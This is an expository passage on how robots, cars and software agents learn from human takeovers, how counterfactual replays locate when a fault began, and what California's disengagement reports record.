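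∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, from *x* = *e* to *x* = *b*

where *f* is the probability density of the delay. This is the chance that the person was responding to that step. For Mountain Car, they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely and ruled out all others.

| Step, in seconds before the key press | Overlap with 0.2 to 0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | None | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
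| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

Suppose the person presses the disapproval key, worth −1, and TAMER had predicted 0 for all four steps. If each step has its own adjustable prediction and the learning rate is 0.2, the predictions for the last three rows fall by 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. Some of this blame goes to steps the person did not object to. Over many key presses, though, the bad action recurs while the steps around it vary, so it receives the most blame.

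On the bend, the same distribution would put a quarter of the blame on each of steps 16 to 19 and none on the onset. A designer could instead use the lags that Mole and colleagues measured. For this fault, about two-thirds of lags fall between 1.7 and 2.8 seconds, so two-thirds of the blame would go to steps −6 to 4. That is much closer to the onset, but about half of all the blame would fall on steps before the fault began. The distribution would also be wrong for any other severity. For the mildest fault in the lag table, it should centre on a point 48 steps before the takeover. The designer would have to know the fault already to choose the right distribution.

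TAMER learns nothing from steps where the person gives no feedback, because they may have stopped paying attention or left. It therefore never treats a missed fault as approval. But the person gives no feedback during most of the log from a working car, so TAMER would discard most of the log.

### Learning from the decision not to step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat silence as information. In their model, a supervisor compares what she would do with what she expects the robot to do, and takes over if the difference is worth the effort. The probability of a takeover in state *s* is

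P(takeover | *s*) = Σ π<sub>h</sub>(*a* | *s*) Φ(Q(*s*, *a*) − Q̂(*s*) − *c*)

The sum covers each action *a* the human might take, weighted by how likely she is to choose it. Q(*s*, *a*) is the value of her action, Q̂(*s*) is the average value of the actions she expects from the robot, and *c* is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability.

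Suppose *c* is 3 and the driver on the bend has only one sensible action. If she expects the car to steer as well as she would, the two values are equal and the chance of a takeover at any step is about 0.1 percent. The chance rises to 16 percent if she expects the car's steering to be worse by 2, and to 98 percent if she expects it to be worse by 5.

The learner knows neither the values nor what the supervisor expects. To eliminate the values, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that she chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>Q</sup>, where Q is the action's value. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The remaining unknowns are the supervisor's policy, which becomes the robot's new policy, and her mental model of the robot. Each is represented by a neural network. Because the formula is smooth,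 the learner can calculate during training how a small change in either network would alter the predicted chance of a takeover.

Half of the training loss measures how well the networks predict, at every step, whether the supervisor takes over. The other half measures how well the new policy predicts her actions after she does. If the networks give a takeover a 60 percent chance and none comes, that step's prediction loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. Training reduces this loss by narrowing the gap between the new policy and what the supervisor is assumed to have expected from the robot. A step without a takeover therefore counts as a sign that the expected action was good enough.

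This is a problem when takeovers come late. The 22 quiet steps on the bend have two possible explanations: the steering was acceptable, or the driver expected normal steering and hadn't yet noticed the bias. Both are consistent with the formula, and a plain log isn't enough to tell which is right. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the supervisor's mental model is accurate, which favours the first explanation, but this assumption doesn't hold when a failure is silent. They acknowledge this limitation, and also that their model uses only the current state, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

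In simulation, MILE matched or beat every rival method on four tasks. But the simulated supervisors decided when to step in using MILE's own formula, so we can learn little about real people from this result. The stronger evidence comes from a test with a human supervisor, in which a real robot arm had to push an eight-sided block through a tight hole. MILE reached 80 percent success after four rounds of three attempts, while the other methods barely improved. In a further study with ten people, MILE predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network classifier or a rule that always predicted no takeover.

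### Decisions that depend on history

A model based on the current state fits people's decisions poorly. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when progress stalls, and they turned this finding into a simple rule for simulated supervisors. If the value of the state has risen by less than δ over the last *k* steps, the supervisor takes over with one probability, and otherwise with a lower one.

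To test the rule, they ranked six learning methods by how well each did with simulated supervisors, then compared the ranking with results from four real people on two simulated tasks. The rule based on progress reproduced the human ranking exactly. A rule based on how bad the current action was, like the one used to test RLIF, matched it less closely. The test was small, and the researchers had tuned *k* and δ to human data. The rule is useful for testing algorithms in simulation, but it needs a value function from a policy that has already learned the task, so a robot still learning couldn't use it to interpret a takeover.

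The same experiment gives reason for caution about results from well-timed simulated takeovers. RLIF, which did well with a simulated judge, failed to learn within the time allowed when real people supervised. Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, gives the human's steps a bonus instead of penalising the step before the takeover. To stop the bonus from rewarding the mistakes that provoked the takeover, Q-OIL keeps a second value estimate, trained without the bonus, and uses only that one for future states.

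In a larger study, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 3,585 physical corrections by 120 people. Each person watched a robot arm carry blocks to holes of matching shape and colour, and could grab the arm at any time. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed fixed paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. Many people waited until the very end to step in.

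Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the time of the first correction from seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal and how efficient its path was. This network did better than one given only the efficiency measure. They conclude that decisions to intervene depend on the history of the motion as well as the current state. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because both networks received the whole history and differed only in the number of features. The stalls that preceded takeovers in Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings are more direct evidence.

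Wang and colleagues also used the timing to infer the person's goal. For each possible goal, their method estimates how likely someone with that goal would have been to step in at that moment. If the arm is moving smoothly towards the red hole, someone who wants the block in the blue hole is much more likely to correct it halfway than someone who wants it in the red one. Adding the timing to where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed improved estimates of the goal, except when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the motion. The timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm right at the goal.

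The exact step at which people take over from a software agent has been hard to predict. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks on websites with an AI agent. People stepped in to correct errors, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and sometimes to stop the agent before it made a mistake they couldn't undo. The researchers then trained language models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would step in.

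The best model predicted 85.3 percent of steps correctly, the same share as a rule that never predicts a takeover. It scored 0.303 on timing, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.151 for a rule that predicts a takeover at every step. The test contained only 251 steps, about 37 of them takeovers.

Guo and colleagues also sorted the users into four styles, including people who rarely stepped in but finished the task themselves when they did, and people who made brief corrections and handed control back. Models trained further on one style generally predicted that style best, except for the group that finished tasks themselves, whose data contained just 11 takeover steps. A single model for all users may therefore fit nobody especially well, but a separate model for each person would have very little data.

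### Asking supervisors how late they were

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, gets some of the missing information from the supervisors themselves. It assumes that a supervisor adds up the robot's recent errors and takes over when the total is too high, much like the accumulated-error account of drivers. Zhu and colleagues write the condition for a takeover at step *t* as

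Σ *c*\*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>) > α, summed from *i* = *t* − *w* to *t*

Here *c*\* is the supervisor's private measure of how bad each step is, *w* is the length of her memory in steps, and α is her intervention threshold. One serious error can exceed the threshold at once, while small errors have to build up. If the steering bias on the bend gives a *c*\* of 1 per step and α is 21, the driver takes over after 22 steps. A bias half as bad would need 43 steps, but if *w* is 30, the total never gets much above 15 and she never takes over. Mole and colleagues' drivers did catch mild faults after longer lags than this, so a model with a short window can fail to predict takeovers for faults that people notice.

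The threshold differs between attentive and distracted supervisors, so the method uses experts' grades of their own takeovers to set it. The grade, α, is on a four-point scale from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a takeover too late to prevent a crash. Experts can grade their takeovers after all the driving is done. A run without a supervisor that ends in a crash automatically gets a 4.

The learner then compares pairs of segments, each *w* steps long. One segment ended in a takeover at threshold α<sub>1</sub>, and the other passed without one at threshold α<sub>2</sub>. The learner may rank the first as worse only if α<sub>1</sub> is at least as high as α<sub>2</sub>, because then

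cost of the takeover segment > α<sub>1</sub> ≥ α<sub>2</sub> ≥ cost of the untouched segment

Even a segment caught late cannot be ranked above every untouched segment. If its grade is 3, its cost is above 3, but an untouched segment from a run with a threshold of 4 could have a cost of up to 4. A segment caught promptly, with a grade of 1, can be ranked above even fewer untouched segments, because many that a lax supervisor ignored could be worse.

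The comparison rule prevents contradictions when supervision changes. Suppose a fault has a cost of 0.1 per step. A strict supervisor with a threshold of 1 takes over after about ten steps, and a relaxed one with a threshold of 2 takes over after about twenty. A learner that didn't account for the thresholds would treat the same ten steps as bad in one run and acceptable in the other. Under the rule, the learner never ranks these two segments against each other.

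From the permitted comparisons, the learner estimates its own cost for each step, *c*(*s*, *a*). If C<sub>1</sub> and C<sub>2</sub> are the total costs of the two segments, the predicted probability that the first is worse is

P = *e*<sup>C₁</sup> / (*e*<sup>C₁</sup> + *e*<sup>C₂</sup>)

and the loss is −ln P. With totals of 2 and 1 in the right order, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the totals reversed, the loss is 1.31, so training raises the cost of the takeover segment and lowers that of the other. Steps that are common in both kinds of segment get pushed both ways and end up with little blame. Steps found mostly before takeovers keep theirs. This is how the method can pick out the faulty steps in a long window without blaming the whole window.

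When the researchers trained the cost on comparisons alone, 99 percent of runs on the Highway task described below ended in failure. They therefore added a second loss, which adds random noise to a human action and trains the learner to give the altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. Finally, they trained the robot's policy to copy the human where she had acted and to choose low-cost actions everywhere, including the early steps of a fault that she let pass.

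### What the delay labels achieved

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human supervisors on three tasks in a simple driving simulator. In Highway, a car had to get as far as possible along a busy four-lane road. The others were crossing a roundabout and turning left at an intersection without a traffic light. The table shows the share of runs that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

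| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

On Highway, the car drove almost twice as far as with HG-DAgger, at a slightly lower speed. On Intersection, the differences are about the size of the spread between results, and HG-DAgger completed the turn 52 percent of the time, against 51. The researchers suggest that other simulated cars often crashed and blocked the road there, which limited every method. Highway also had the most takeovers to learn from, over 2,200.

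Part of the advantage on Highway came from extra data, because the method also learned from runs without a supervisor. When the researchers removed these runs, the failure rate rose to 0.50, which is a fairer comparison with HG-DAgger's 0.85. Accurate grades also mattered. Before each run, the researchers had given the expert a target threshold as guidance. When they trained on these targets instead of the expert's own grades, the failure rate was 0.58. The grades therefore contain information about delay, though rough ones are still useful.

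Zhu and colleagues don't report how many people supervised the driving. One careful expert might have given all the grades, and the tests don't show whether two supervisors would grade the same takeover alike. This matters because the comparison rule treats a grade of 2 from one person as equal to a 2 from another.

Their humanoid experiment used a programmed supervisor, so it cannot answer that question, but it does show roughly how much delay matters. Long delays cut HG-DAgger's reward from 4,165 to 3,343. Learning from Delayed Interventions, trained on the same late takeovers, reached 3,863 and so recovered about three-fifths of the lost reward, though results varied by around 300 either way. Prompt takeovers still produced a higher reward than late ones with good labels.

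### Extending a takeover into the future

A supervisor who steps in early creates a different gap in the data, because she prevents the dangerous states and the robot never learns what to do in them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) fills this gap with forecasts. Once a second, the system predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action, and shows the path on the supervisor's screen. She takes over if the path looks unsafe.

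The learner then assumes that she would have preferred her own action to the robot's in the next L forecast states as well as the current one. For each of these states, *s*, it adds the loss

−ln σ(β[ln π(*a*<sub>h</sub> | *s*) − ln π(*a*<sub>r</sub> | *s*)])

where *a*<sub>h</sub> is the human's action, *a*<sub>r</sub> is the robot's, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy π comes to favour the human's action. The learner also copies the human's actions in the states she really visited.

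If L is too small, the training data leaves out many of the dangerous states, but if it is too large, the assumption no longer holds, because a turn of the wheel that suits the car now may be too weak when the car is half off the road. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the human's, with one term that shrinks as L grows and another that grows with it. In their driving simulator, an L of four steps (0.4 seconds) worked best.

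With five students as supervisors, the policy completed 76 percent of test drives after 10,000 steps of training, which took 12 minutes. The next best method completed 46 percent, and its supervisors controlled the car for 49 percent of the steps, compared with 29 percent for the first policy. In a further test with a program as supervisor, success fell from 81 to 42 percent when the researchers removed the losses based on the forecast states.

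Forecasts extend blame forwards from the takeover, so they don't help find where a fault began. After a takeover at step 22 on the bend, the learner would get new examples for the steps that followed but none for steps 0 to 21. The display wouldn't have made the driver much quicker either. A one-second forecast would first show the car leaving its lane at about step 30, after the average driver has taken over. A forecast that assumed the steering was working properly wouldn't show the drift at all.

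Unnecessary takeovers now do more harm, because each one produces several wrong examples. If a driver takes over to leave the motorway, the learner records steering towards the exit as better than driving straight on, both where she steered and at four imagined points further along.

### What the designer has to supply

Each method replaces the unknown onset with some other fact about the supervisor.

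| Method | What the designer must supply | Steps without a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | The distribution of reaction delays | Ignored |
| MILE | The effort of stepping in | Evidence that the expected action was good enough |
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | The length of her memory and a grade for each takeover | Cost no more than her threshold at the time |
| Predictive Preference Learning | How far ahead her correction still applies | Ignored |

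Reaction delays are the easiest of these to measure, but for a slow fault most of the lag is the time the error takes to become noticeable. Effort is harder to measure. Korkmaz and Bıyık set *c* by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150, and in simulation they chose it to keep takeovers below 30 percent of steps. These values make the model behave sensibly, but they don't measure anyone's effort. Grades are the most direct evidence about an individual takeover, but the supervisor can only grade a fault she eventually noticed.

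None of the four has a category for a takeover unrelated to a fault. Even the mildest grade on Zhu and colleagues' scale describes a minor mistake, so a driver who took over to take an exit would have to choose a grade that blamed the car, unless someone removed the takeover from the data first.

### When trust changes during training

All of these quantities can change while the robot learns, and researchers disagree about the direction. Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to become more tolerant as they come to trust the robot. Knox and Stone suggested in 2009 that people instead demand more from a program as it improves, but they hadn't tested the idea. Wang and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which people stepped in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot looked more competent. A method that assumes either direction could therefore make the errors worse.

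*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) recommends giving recent signals more weight, so that the learner follows the supervisor's current standards, whether they have risen or fallen. But if she has become complacent, her current standards are the wrong ones to follow, and the learner gradually forgets the objections she made when she was paying attention.

MILE is more exposed to complacency. It keeps the data from every round and fits a single mental model to all of it, although a supervisor's expectations in the first round may differ greatly from those in the last. If her trust grows faster than the robot improves, she stops taking over for some faults, the learner treats her inaction as evidence that they are acceptable, and the next policy is more likely to repeat them. Takeovers become rarer, which may raise her trust further.

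Grades break this cycle only in part. A supervisor who admits that a takeover came late tells the learner that the steps before it may have been bad, even though she did not intervene. But if she never notices the fault, there is no takeover to grade. The crashes in Zhu and colleagues' runs without a supervisor don't have this weakness, because each gets a 4 regardless of how much anyone trusts the car. They are easy to collect in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but a developer testing on public roads cannot remove the driver and let the car crash.

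## Replaying the trajectory to find when the fault began

Developers can't remove the driver from a car on a public road to see what happens, so they use a recording of the drive to run the test in a simulator. They restore the state the car was in at the takeover, leave the automated system in control and watch whether the car leaves its lane. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one thing about a past event to find out whether the outcome changes too. Repeating it from earlier and earlier states can show when the trouble began, without any model of the driver's reaction time or tolerance.

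### Stepping back from the takeover

Suppose the car on the bend starts to follow the wrong road marking at step 0 and the driver takes over at step 22. The simulator varies small things at random, such as camera noise, so two replays from the same state can end differently. The developer can then work backwards:

1. Restore the state at the takeover and let the system drive on, 100 times. The share of runs in which the car stays in its lane is the recovery probability for that state.
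2. Go back a few steps and do the same, and continue until the recovery probability stops rising.
3. Look for the onset just after the last state where the probability was still normal, and test that stretch one step at a time.

The table shows invented results for two faults. One car follows the wrong marking on about three drives in a hundred. The other has a software flaw that makes it understeer on this bend every time.

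| Replay starts at step | Wrong marking, system left in control | Constant understeer, system left in control | Competent driver takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| 12 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 22 (takeover) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 34 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

For the wrong marking, the recovery probability falls from 97 to 80 percent between steps 0 and 4, so the fault began in that stretch. With 100 runs, the standard error of the 80 percent figure is 4 points, so the fall is too large to be chance. Finding the exact step takes far more runs. If each step lowers the probability by about 4 points, measuring that drop with a standard error of one point takes about 1,800 runs from each state.

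For the constant understeer, the probability is zero even at step −8, when the car is still driving well, because every replay runs into the same flaw. The developer therefore has to change the car's actions as well as the starting point, for example by substituting a competent driver's actions. The substitution makes no difference before step 0, because the car and the driver steer alike. The onset is the first step where their steering differs.

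The last column shows how late a rescue could still succeed, but not when the fault began. The *RoboRecover* experiments showed that the result also depends on who continues the run.

Replays can also distinguish early takeovers from unnecessary ones. Suppose the driver took over at step −8. Her takeover was early if the replayed car goes on to understeer, and unnecessary if the car gets round the bend in nearly every run.

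### Waymo's simulated contacts

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) applied the first step of this procedure to a whole fleet. Its data covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and 65,000 miles they drove without an operator in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

For each disengagement, Waymo restored the car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the operator took over, then simulated the next few seconds. The simulation ran the software the car was using at the time. A newer version would have made the results look too good, because engineers had used the same disengagements to improve it.

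The cars touched something in 20 real events, and 27 disengagements led to a contact in simulation, for a total of 47. In two of the real contacts, the operator had already taken over, and simulating the event without the takeover produced a somewhat worse collision. Schwall and colleagues count those two by their simulated outcomes, so their totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. A contact could be as slight as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Eight of the 47 were serious enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of these were simulated.

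According to the simulation, more than 99.9 percent of disengagements prevented no contact in the seconds that followed. If that share applies to these 6.1 million miles, the 29 simulated contacts imply at least 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles.

Takeovers whose replays showed no contact may still have followed a fault. A car can drift across an empty lane or run a red light at an empty junction without hitting anything. The understeering car on the bend would count as a contact only if it hit something after leaving its lane. The replays also started at the disengagement, so they can show whether the operator was needed, but not when something went wrong before she acted.

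In four of the simulated contacts, reviewers could disagree about when the fault began, or whether the Waymo car was at fault at all. In each, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when another vehicle tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over, but in simulation the car turned into the other vehicle's path. One reviewer might date the fault to the start of the turn, another might date it to the moment when the car should first have noticed the vehicle, and a third might blame only the other driver.

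### How other road users would have reacted

Once the simulated car departs from the recording, other road users' recorded movements may no longer make sense. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation without the operator, the car keeps slowing, and the recorded car behind drives through it.

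Waymo therefore replaced another road user's recorded path with a model of human collision avoidance whenever that path overlapped the Waymo car's. The model gives the other driver a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving. For simplicity, it produces one response to each situation, although real drivers vary. At 15 metres a second, a driver behind who takes half a second longer to react travels another 7.5 metres before starting to brake, which could easily turn a near miss into a collision.

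In one case, a driver came towards the Waymo car in the wrong lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a complete stop and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour, because Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would have kept going. If Waymo had modelled an alert driver, this might not have been one of the eight most serious events.

Some simulated contacts might never have happened on the road, and some simulated near misses might have been crashes if the other driver had been distracted. Schwall and colleagues suggest that assigning each disengagement a probability of contact could improve the method. This would also suit the procedure for dating the fault, since a recovery probability should reflect the different ways other people might react as well as random variation in the car. Waymo also warns, about its simulations of reconstructed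 crashes, that replaying a single incident from police-report data is difficult.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) explains why a simulator that accurately predicts accidents in tests of one driving policy may fail for the next. The new policy might, with a probability of one in 100 million, do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model. A replay has the same problem whenever it changes what the car did. Short replays are safer because the simulated traffic has less time to diverge from the real traffic.

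### Blame time

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid predicting what other drivers will do by limiting what each driver may assume about the others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, formally defines the moment when two cars entered a dangerous situation. They originally called this moment the blame time, but the current version of the paper mostly calls it the danger threshold time.

The first ingredient is a safe distance. A rear car at speed *v*<sub>r</sub> follows a front car at speed *v*<sub>f</sub>. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its assumed maximum, *B*. The rear car accelerates at *a* during its response time, ρ, and then brakes at no less than *b*. The smallest safe gap is

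*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. A moment is dangerous if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, since they can collide only if both are true. For a collision at time *t*, let *t*<sub>long</sub> be the start of the unbroken stretch up to *t* in which the lengthwise gap was unsafe, and *t*<sub>lat</sub> the same for the sideways gap. The blame time is the later of the two:

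*t*<sub>b</sub> = max(*t*<sub>long</sub>, *t*<sub>lat</sub>)

When two cars drive side by side, the lengthwise gap is already unsafe, so the blame time is when one of them drifts too close to the other. From then on, each car must make a "proper response". A rear car, for instance, must brake at a rate of at least *b* once its response time is over. A car that doesn't respond properly is responsible for the accident.

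Calculating a blame time requires no simulation, but the assumed limits still affect the answer. Suppose the rear car travels at 20 metres a second and the front car at 18, with ρ at 1 second, *a* at 2 metres per second squared and *b* at 4. If we assume the front car can brake at up to 8, the safe gap is about 61 metres. If we assume it can brake at up to 6, the safe gap is 54.5 metres. The actual gap is shrinking by 2 metres a second, so the second assumption makes the blame time 3.4 seconds later, or 34 steps in the log. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

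If all cars respond properly, they provably never collide, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this for movement along the lane with a computer-checked proof. The proofs cannot show that real drivers stay within the assumed limits.

The blame time usually differs from the fault onset. The understeering car's steering was wrong from step 0, but if another car were coming the other way round the bend, the blame time might be step 15, when the understeering car first came too close to the other car's path. With no other car on the road, there would be no blame time.

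Whoever chooses the assumptions has some influence over who gets the blame. Koopman warns in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that robotaxi companies have a strong incentive to blame others. In one case, two robotaxis hit the same vehicle on a single trip as it was being towed, and the company blamed the tow truck for the vehicle's position. A later recall to fix the issue meant the robotaxis had a safety defect. Waymo's study, in which other road users made an error in nearly all 47 events, also relies on the company's own model of how those people would have behaved.

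### Rewinding a robot or a language model

A real robot is harder to rewind than a simulated one. An arm can retrace its movements but cannot undo a spill, and a person who puts the objects back will not place them exactly as they were, so a repeat attempt differs from the first in more ways than the one under test. A software agent has a similar problem if it has sent an email or placed an order, unless it was working in a copy of the real system.

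*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) re-ran a robot policy on 30 simulated tasks. It started each run from the same initial state and replaced one kind of input, such as the wrist camera's view, with an average image during chosen phases. The robot then received new observations from wherever its altered actions had taken it.

The system sometimes completed the task without returning to its original path. A replay should therefore count as a recovery if the outcome is good, even if the movements look nothing like the recording.

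Restoring an earlier state is easy when a language model is solving a mathematics problem, because the state is just the text so far. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used this to test whether correcting a model's first error would rescue a failed solution. They gave the model its own failed attempt and a correct reference solution, then had it find the first wrong step, write a replacement, and continue from there. They used 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 earlier attempts at each.

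| Where the new attempt started | Average success | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| From the problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Just before the first error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Just after the first error, left uncorrected | 0.071% | 29 |
| Just after the first error, replaced by a correction | 1.56% | 80 |

Replacing the error made success about 22 times as likely, but rewinding to just before it made almost no difference because, as with the constant understeer, the system was likely to fail again even from a good state. A developer who only rewound would have concluded that the step was harmless.

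The increase doesn't prove that each marked step caused the failure, because a correction can also contain a hint. Yang and colleagues discarded corrections that revealed the final answer, but the model could still see the reference solution when it wrote the rest. When it wrote corrections without the solution, average success was 0.17 percent.

The researchers used another language model to locate the first errors, and it placed more than 60 percent of them after the 50th step. Penalizing every step of a failed attempt would therefore often penalize at least 50 good ones. The researchers instead trained the model on the good steps followed by the correction, leaving out the rest of the failed attempt. After further reinforcement learning, accuracy on one set of olympiad-level problems was nearly 14 percent higher than the original model's.

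### How far back agents trace a failure

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have rescued the run. Finding that step can take many replays. An alternative is to have a language model read the record and pick a step, but how well this works depends partly on what the record contains.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, tested this with AI agents that write programs for robots. After each round of simulated attempts, the agent read a report and revised its program. Some reports gave only the result of the whole attempt, some gave the result of each motion, and some covered each "skill", a meaningful unit of work such as locating or grasping an object. The table shows how often the revised programs succeeded on new layouts, for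 all five tasks together and for three of them.

| Report covers | All five tasks | Hanging a wrench | Meshing a gear | Packing syringes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole attempt | 25% | 7% | 10% | 90% |
| Each motion | 36% | 45% | 80% | 55% |
| Each skill | 52% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

Agents that saw only the final result repeatedly blamed the robot's last reach for failing to hang the wrench. The error came earlier, when the program misjudged the position of the ring on the wrench. A report on each skill exposed this error, but a report on each motion could show it only after it caused a wrong movement, because locating an object involves no motion.

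Agents with more detailed reports also traced failures further back before editing the program. But when the fault was already visible in the final scene, as when a syringe lay across the opening of the box, agents did best with the shortest report.

These success rates measure how often agents repair a program, which is only indirect evidence of how well they can tell when the fault began. An agent might fix a program without finding the earliest error, or find the error and fix it badly. Still, the wrench task suggests an easy improvement to takeover logs. If the car on the bend had recorded its estimate of the road's curvature at each step, an engineer could compare the estimates with a map and might see the error at step 0 without running any replays.

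### When two errors share the blame

Even a complete record of one failure may not settle which of two errors caused it. Suppose the car enters the bend too fast and then understeers, and would have left its lane if the driver had not taken over. Either error alone might have been enough, or it might have taken both. The table shows how the replays would turn out in each case.

| Corrected in the replay | If either error was enough | If both errors were needed |
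|---|---|---|
| Neither | Leaves the lane | Leaves the lane |
| Speed only | Leaves the lane | Stays in the lane |
| Steering only | Leaves the lane | Stays in the lane |
| Both | Stays in the lane | Stays in the lane |

A single recording supplies only the first row, which is the same in both cases. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two abstract errors, *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>. If both occurred and the attempt failed, the record fits the rule "failure if *E*<sub>1</sub> or *E*<sub>2</sub>" and the rule "failure if *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>" equally well.

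The definition based on the earliest successful correction works poorly when the speed and the steering were both wrong. If either error alone was enough to cause the failure, correcting only one would not have saved the car, so no step qualifies. If both errors were needed, the definition selects the speed error because it came first, although correcting the steering would have worked just as well.

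Replaying all four combinations resolves the ambiguity. Kim and Park use a formula for pairs of inputs that also works for pairs of corrections. Let V be the chance that the car stays in its lane. The interaction between the two corrections is

V(both) − V(speed only) − V(steering only) + V(neither)

If a successful replay scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, the interaction between two errors is the score with both corrected, minus the scores with each corrected alone, plus the score with neither corrected. It equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if either error was enough to cause the failure, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if both were needed. Ten possible errors would give 1,024 combinations, so a developer would have to test a sample of them.

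Diao and colleagues don't run such replays. Their training method, ECHO, divides the blame equally among the responsible steps as a neutral convention. An equal split is fair in both columns of the table because the two errors have identical roles. But it would be wrong if the speed was harmless and the understeer alone would have taken the car out of its lane, and one recording can't rule that out either.

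To decide which steps are responsible, ECHO uses a language model as a judge. The judge first reads the whole record to propose errors, then assesses each selected step using only what the agent could see at the time. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy item A with a gift card:

- The agent selects item B by mistake, which is a new error.
- It checks whether B is in stock. Nothing has yet revealed the mistake, so this step gets no blame of its own.
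- It carries on with B after the mismatch has become visible. This is a missed correction, and it shares the blame for the wrong item equally with the first step.
- It switches to A and gets some credit, but less than the penalty for the original mistake, so that it can't profit from making errors and fixing them.
- It pays by credit card, which is a separate error.

A rule that blamed only the first error would leave out both the missed correction and the wrong payment. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a model trained with ECHO scored 2.8 points higher than one trained with that rule. On a second benchmark, penalizing every error was the best of the simpler rules, and ECHO scored 4.4 points higher. Performance fell most when the researchers removed the separate assessment of what the agent could see at each step.

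## What public disengagement and crash reports record

A company that tests self-driving cars can replay its own recordings, but outsiders have only what regulators make it publish. From 2014 to 2026, the main public source was the annual disengagement reports that every company testing such cars on California's public roads had to file with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Claims Journal (2020) described these figures as the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public, and noted that the companies had begun to question the figures' value.

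### What companies had to file

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when either "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or safe operation requires the test driver to disengage and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". A driver who took over just to leave the motorway met neither condition.

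In its final form, the rule required each company to report:

- the type of road where each disengagement happened, such as a freeway, street or parking facility
- whether the car had a driver at the time, and whether it could operate without one
- who or what ended the autonomous mode: the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger
- a plain-language description of the cause, including weather, traffic or construction
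- the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month

The rule didn't require reports to state when the fault began, how serious it was or what would have happened without the takeover. It also didn't require mileage by road type, so nobody can calculate separate disengagement rates for freeways and city streets. For the car on the bend, an entry might give the road as a street, the initiator as the test driver and the cause as a drift towards the edge of the lane. It would leave out the 2.2-second lag and the 1.8 seconds that remained.

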